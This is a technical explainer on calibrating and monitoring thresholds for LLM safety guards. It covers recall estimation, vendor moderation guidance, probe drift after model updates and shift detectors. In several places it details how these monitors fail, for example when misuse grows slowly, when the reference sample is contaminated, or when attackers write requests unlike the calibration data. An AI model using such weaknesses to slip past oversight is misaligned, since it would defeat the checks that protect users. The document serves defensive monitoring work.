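Reviewers can estimate the number of correct flags by labelling a sample of flagged requests, but the harmful requests the guard misses are scattered among all the unflagged ones. In the running example, the guard leaves 979,120 requests a day unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. If reviewers read 2,000 of these at random, they will most likely find no harmful ones. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged requests is then 0.15%, or about 1,470 missed requests a day. Since the guard catches 900 a day, reviewers could conclude only that its recall is at least 38%, although it is really 90%.

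Reading more requests improves the estimate slowly. A sample of 50,000 would contain about five harmful requests, and finding five would put misses at no more than about 206 a day and recall at 81% or more. Reading that sample at a minute per request would take over 800 hours.

Label errors can also make estimated recall far too low. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of benign requests as harmful, they would find about 20 false misses in the sample of 2,000, and estimated recall would fall to 8%. A second reviewer should check every apparent miss. Even then, if both reviewers made independent errors at that rate, they would both mislabel one benign request in 10,000, so false misses would be about as common as real ones.

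**Sampling weighted by score** gives reviewers more requests that are likely to be harmful. Markov and colleagues combined random requests with ones that scored high or near 0.5. About 40% of the selected requests had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample, and each category of harm was 10 to 22 times as common. They were collecting training examples, so they could ignore each request's probability of selection. Someone estimating recall has to record that probability and weight each harmful request accordingly, as Pinterest does when it estimates prevalence.

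The weighted estimate is unbiased if every request has some chance of selection, but any single estimate will usually be too optimistic. Suppose that 80 of the guard's 100 daily misses are among the 50,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and 20 are among the other 929,120. Reviewers label 5,000 requests from the high-scoring group and 1,000 from the rest. They will find about eight harmful requests in the high-scoring group, which represent 80 misses, and almost certainly none in the rest. Estimated recall is then 92%, close to the truth. But finding none in 1,000 low-scoring requests is still consistent with about 2,780 misses in that group, so recall could be as low as 24%. The deployer has labelled three times as many requests as in the random sample of 2,000 but can rule out less, because fewer of the labels are in the low-scoring group, where most of the uncertainty lies.

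**A second detector** can find harm that the guard scored low. Suppose it finds 500 harmful requests, which reviewers confirm, and the guard had flagged 450 of them. If the two detectors miss requests independently, the guard's recall is 450/500, or 90%. In practice, both will probably catch blunt requests and miss disguised ones, which makes the estimate too high. The guard might have flagged 490 of the 500, for an estimate of 98%, implying 18 misses a day instead of 100. A detector that works differently, for example by using account behaviour instead of text, should reduce this bias.

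**Seeded test prompts** are harmful requests that the deployer writes or collects and sends through the live system. Their labels are known, so they give a precise estimate of the guard's recall with little labeling work. If the guard catches 180 of 200, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on such prompts runs from about 85% to 94%. This estimate covers only attacks that the testers thought of. It will be too high if the prompts come from public datasets that the guard trained on, and it could be too low if expert testers write harder attacks than most users do. The deployer should keep test accounts out of its base-rate estimates and exempt them from automatic bans.

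These three estimates are most useful together. If the guard catches 95% of the seeded prompts but the second detector keeps finding a kind of harm that the guard misses, the seeded prompts need updating. A deployer still can't honestly promise a minimum recall unless it has labelled a very large random sample.

Conformal risk control can cap the miss rate too. For a 10% cap, it needs at least nine harmful examples, the same minimum as in Li and colleagues' medical audit. However, the guarantee applies to future harmful requests only if they resemble the examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to write requests that don't.

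### Subgroups, release and records

A random sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 100 from a language that makes up 1% of traffic, so the deployer has to sample extra requests from small groups. A sample of 300 benign requests makes a large problem easy to see. With a 1% false-positive budget, the guard should flag about three of them, so 15 flags would be strong evidence that the threshold is wrong for that group. But if the deployer checks 20 groups at 95% confidence, about one will look bad by chance. A fresh sample from that group can show whether the problem is real before anyone changes its threshold.

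The deployer then applies the new threshold to perhaps 1% of accounts. If it applied the threshold to a random 1% of requests instead, a user blocked by a stricter threshold could resend the request and would probably face the old one. In the running example, 1% of accounts would send about 10,000 requests a day, enough to show within a day if the flag rate is double the forecast. The deployer should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because people can always find a reason to continue once the test is under way.

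The record should include the guard, prompt and policy versions, the score formula, the sampling dates and method, the labels, and the threshold at full precision. It should also state the budget, the error bound, any groups with too little data, and who approved the decision. These details make it much easier to repeat the procedure after the guard or the traffic changes.

### What moderation providers recommend

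OpenAI's moderation service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. In an example from OpenAI's guide *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The guide doesn't give the cut-offs for the flags, and a user on OpenAI's forum says in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* that they are unpublished and aren't 0.50.

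OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures how well the service ranks text in each category by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures come from public data, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for any threshold, so a deployer can't use them to predict the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

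OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan had promised much more consistent scores across future models, but a small change can still matter in the tail, where thresholds usually are. A deployer can at least choose when to retest by requesting the dated version of the model instead of the latest one.

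Markov and colleagues' paper is more helpful on the procedure and gives good evidence for using live traffic. On OpenAI's traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621. The experiment was about training, but a threshold set on public data faces the same mismatch with live traffic.

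Software around a guard can add another threshold. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* documents a wrapper that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if any category scores above 0.5. Raising the 0.5 threshold to reduce false positives may change little, because the wrapper still rejects every text that OpenAI flags.

Microsoft's Azure filters sort content by severity, not by the probability that it breaks a policy. A mild insult has low severity even when it certainly breaks a policy. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four levels (safe, low, medium and high) and gives medium as the default threshold for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. With so few levels, there may be no setting close to a 1% budget.

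Microsoft advises customers who find a false positive or negative to confirm the error, try other severity settings, create a custom category if necessary, and report any remaining errors to its support team. It also suggests blocklists for harmful content that the filter misses. This is sensible advice for individual mistakes, but it doesn't include a sample size or an error bound, so a customer could easily fix the latest complaint and make the overall error rate worse. Microsoft trained and tested the models in eight languages, and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases.

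Google's guidance for Perspective is the most specific about thresholds, and it bases them partly on how many moderators a site has. As ModsysML reproduces it, a site with few moderators might hold comments for review if they score 0.9 or more and publish the rest. A publisher with many moderators might review everything and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7. For researchers, Google suggests 0.7 or 0.9 to study harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 to filter training data. A score of 0.9 means nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic, so these thresholds don't transfer to a guard whose score estimates whether a text breaks a policy.

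Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, recommended against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will shut it down after December 31, 2026. Its remaining users will then have to set new thresholds on another tool.

Open guards give the deployer the most control if the software exposes a score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documents a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that returns only the verdict and the categories, so the deployer can't adjust the threshold. Using these verdicts, Mozilla.ai measured a false-positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench. A deployer who runs the model directly can calculate a score from the token probabilities and choose a different threshold.

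If a guard can only output "block" or "allow", the deployer can still change its instructions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a system prompt that lets through as many benign requests as possible while keeping the certified rate of missed attacks below a limit. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 test attacks, even if the guard misses none. If the deployer tries 20 prompts on the same attacks and keeps the best, a simple correction for the number of attempts raises the minimum to 117.

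## Finding out when a threshold has stopped working

False positives that were within budget at launch can exceed it later, even if nobody changes the threshold. The provider may release a new version of the guard, or the deployer may replace the model whose internal signals the guard reads. New customers may send benign requests that score higher than those from earlier customers. Misuse may surge, or the company may change its policy on what counts as harmful.

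A deployer can look for these changes by tracking the flag rate, the precision of a reviewed sample of flags, and the guard's scores on a fixed set of benign prompts. The deployer labels and stores these prompts before launch and can run them through the guard again at any time.

| What changed | Flag rate | Precision of reviewed flags | Scores of stored benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the guard, or of a model it reads | Often jumps on the day of the update | Usually moves the opposite way | Change |
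| New users whose benign requests score higher | Rises | Falls | Same |
| More misuse that the guard catches | Rises slightly | Rises | Same |
| More misuse that the guard misses | Barely changes | Barely changes | Same |
| Stricter policy, applied by reviewers but not by the guard | Same | Rises | Same, but some prompts may no longer count as benign |

A new version of a classifier can change what its scores mean. When OpenAI moved its moderation service to a model based on GPT-4o, Kivlichan explained that the company had calibrated the new scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category. If a guard model's instructions contain the policy, editing the policy can change the scores too, so the deployer should treat the edit as a new version.

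### Why the flag rate isn't enough

The hypothetical guard normally flags 20,880 of a million requests a day. Suppose it flags 21,760 one day, a rise of 4%. The same count could mean either that misuse has doubled from 1,000 requests to 2,000, with the guard still catching 90% of them, or that misuse is unchanged and the false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 2.09%.

The deployer can tell the two explanations apart by reviewing a random sample of 500 flags. If misuse has doubled, 8.3% of flags are correct, and the sample should contain about 41 harmful requests. If false alarms have increased, 4.1% are correct, and the sample should contain about 21. The deployer has to track both precision and the number of flags, because if misuse and the false-positive rate both doubled, the number of flags would double while precision stayed at 4.3%.

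### Updating the model that a probe reads

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained probes that read the internal signals of open models, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran each probe, with its threshold unchanged, on an updated version of the model.

In 18 such comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by half or more in one. AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, so a deployer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes in the false-positive rate.

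The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. On a million benign requests, that would mean about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because scores rose for both kinds of prompt. Both rates fell between two versions of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its previous level and the detection rate from 74% to 37%.

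Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from a shift in the mean and spread of benign scores. In 63 tests, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. This reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the tests. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73%.

The 10-in-18 figure probably overstates the risk of a routine update. Eight of the ten increases were among the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Deployers would rarely make that change to a running product, and the prompts for the instruction-tuned models lacked their usual chat formatting. The other nine comparisons were mostly between successive chat models or successive stages of training. Three of those nine changed the rate by a factor of two or more, which is still a lot for an update that the deployer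 may not have scheduled.

Thresholds with a 5% target were less fragile, with the false-positive rate at least doubling in five of the 18 comparisons, against ten at the 1% target. The kind of training also mattered when Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves. The worst false-positive rate at any layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions and 21 times its target after 25 steps on safety data. Each figure comes from one training run, but a deployer who fine-tunes a model to make it safer should retest any probe that reads it.

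A guard that reads only text doesn't depend on the main model's internal signals. Changing the main model could still affect the guard if it screens responses, because the new model may write longer or differently worded answers.

### Which checks detect the change

Shire and Kim compared several checks that need no new labels. They used 156 cases, each combining one update with one layer of the model. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

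| Check | Large changes detected | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence, which estimates performance from the guard's confidence | 47.9% | Over 89.8% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the mean and spread of stored benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
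| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in stored benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It caught more of the large changes than any other method, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases without a large change. A shift among prompts that score far below the threshold can trigger it without changing any decisions.

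Directly comparing the old and new models' internal signals was also unreliable. A standard measure of similarity between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold is the simplest check in the table and among the best. Some of its errors are probably due to chance, since only about ten of the 1,000 prompts in each set scored above the threshold before the update.

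The same prompts can be used to correct the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, resetting it on the stored prompts' new scores brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, but didn't always restore detection. With the reset threshold, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset after the Mistral update, down from 40%, and 63% on another, down from 71%. In the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

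Those averages cover many random splits of the data, and a single reset on a small sample is less exact. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts with a 5% target gave false-positive rates of 4% to 9% on other prompts. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a reset restored the rate only when the benign prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. The deployer must protect the stored prompts from tampering, since they determine the new threshold.

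### A simple check with 10,000 prompts

Suppose a deployer has stored 10,000 benign prompts and the guard's false-positive rate is 1%. The guard should flag about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

A count of 150 is five standard deviations too high, which is a clear alarm. A count of 50 is an equally clear alarm, and it suggests that the guard now catches less harm too. In the running example, the check takes about as much computation as 1% of a day's traffic, so a deployer could easily do it before every update.

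Comparing the count with the one at launch is better than comparing it with 100, because a deployer who set the threshold with a safety margin may have started at 83. Comparing individual prompts is even more sensitive. If an update pushes 20 prompts above the threshold and drops 5 below it, the count rises only from 100 to 115, which looks unremarkable. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 250 times.

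Counting how many stored prompts the guard flags can't detect new kinds of benign traffic. If a hospital starts using the system and sends 5% of all benign requests, and the guard flags a fifth of the hospital's, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.95%. The count on the stored prompts doesn't change, so only a fresh sample of benign requests would show the increase.

It also can't detect a loss of recall that doesn't change the scores of benign requests. To check for that, the deployer can also rerun its seeded harmful prompts. A guard that catches 90% of them should flag about 450 of 500, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 420 would therefore be a strong warning, but an unchanged count wouldn't rule out misses on new attacks.

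### Monitoring live traffic

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that labels rarely arrive in real time, so checks based on them may take days or weeks to find a problem. Leong instead tested monitors that compare recent scores with a fixed reference sample and raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

Ordinary variety in benign traffic can set off such a monitor. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the benign traffic included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The reference sample therefore has to cover the deployment's real mix of uses, and the deployer has to update it when a new product launches.

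More frequent checking also produces more false alarms. If a daily check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the deployer can expect three or four a year.

A cumulative test can detect changes too small to identify from one day's data. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 fresh benign requests a day, and the guard's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Getting 15 flags in a day instead of 10 could easily be chance, but getting 150 over ten days instead of 100 is very unlikely to be. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of the excess and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative.

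In Leong's simulation, CUSUM could detect a change that affected 4% of traffic after about 930 requests. A monitor that used only the latest 100 scores could detect a change only if it affected at least 20% of traffic, but did so after about 365 requests. A deployer worried about both sudden attacks and slow drift may want both kinds of test.

None of this helps much if the deployer monitors only blocked requests. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note that when a guard misses harmful traffic, that traffic is passed and the block count doesn't change. They used Llama Guard 3's internal signals to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, and monitored passed and blocked items separately.

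Sandoval and Topcu tested this by gradually adding material from one unfamiliar harm category to recorded traffic, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, roughly 420 of the added items had arrived. An 11.5% share is over a hundred times the base rate in the running example, although a slower rise would give a monitor more data at each level. A simpler comparison of the guard's scores also detected the new material in all 100 runs, typically at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams, compared with 14 for their monitor.

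After an alarm, the deployer still has to label data. In a separate experiment, Sandoval and Topcu retrained their error estimator after each alarm and tested it on held-out items. They found an acceptable update in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels per alarm. Their samples contained a lot of harmful material, so a deployer with a base rate of 0.1% would need many more labels.

### Which changes a reset can repair

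Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured what it takes to repair a system after its traffic changes. They studied classifiers that act only when confident enough and otherwise abstain. Coverage is the share of requests the system acts on, and accuracy here is the share of those actions that are correct. The accuracy target was 90%.

The shift tests used a model that sorts users' requests by intent. When out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the model's categories, rose to 30% of traffic, accuracy under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. This rise is a label shift, so reweighting the old data can correct for it.

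| Change in traffic | Repair | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | Fresh labels | None, because no threshold passed | 0% |

In a conditional shift, the requests look the same but the right answers change. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't help, because the change isn't visible in the inputs. Fresh labels restored accuracy after a 5% shift, but the system then acted on only about half of requests. After a 10% shift, it had to abstain on everything.

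A threshold can also stop working when the policy changes. If a company bans a kind of request that it used to allow, the guard will still give those requests low scores even though they now count as harmful. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them may flag a lot of benign traffic, in which case the deployer needs to change the guard's instructions or retrain it.

Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic, was slow to detect small conditional shifts. Within 2,000 probe requests, it detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5%. After a policy change, a deployer should therefore relabel the stored prompts and a sample of recent traffic under the new rules straight away, rather than wait for an alarm.

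These experiments concerned intent sorting, so the percentages won't carry over to a guard.

### How often to reset

The false-positive rate is worth checking as soon as the operator updates the guard model, replaces the main model that a probe reads, edits the policy or takes on a large new customer. If the rate has changed, the threshold needs to be reset. Between such events, testing a fresh sample of benign requests every month or quarter should catch gradual changes in what users write.

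Resetting more often keeps the threshold closer to current traffic, but every reset adds sampling error. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% budget, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a weekly reset on a sample that small could move the threshold up and down even if the traffic stayed the same.

The more serious danger is that a real rise in misuse can push the reset threshold too high. Shire and Kim tested a reset that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled requests. It worked well when 1% of requests were harmful both before and after an update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the threshold rose too, and in seven comparisons on one dataset the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. A reset on stored benign prompts avoids this problem, because new misuse can't enter the sample.

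Updating a monitor's reference sample carries the same risk. In some of Sandoval and Topcu's tests, several campaigns followed one another, and after each repair the reference sample included traffic from the campaign the monitor had just detected. In one series, traffic from earlier campaigns eventually made up 54% of the sample, and a fraud campaign then raised no alarm. In another it made up 42.5%, and the monitor missed a campaign involving material harm. Both categories had set off an alarm in every run that began with clean traffic. Traffic was labelled only after an alarm, so Sandoval and Topcu couldn't tell how much damage the two missed campaigns did.

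Slow growth in misuse is easy to miss, even without a campaign. If misuse grows by 20% a month, each month looks much like the last, but after a year misuse is almost nine times as common. A deployer should therefore compare current traffic with traffic at launch as well as with last month's. As long as the guard stays the same, the deployer can keep counting how many requests the launch threshold would flag and reviewing a sample of them.

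Before raising a threshold, the deployer can also review some of the requests that the guard would stop flagging. If far more of them are harmful than at launch, misuse is probably driving the higher scores, and raising the threshold would let it through.
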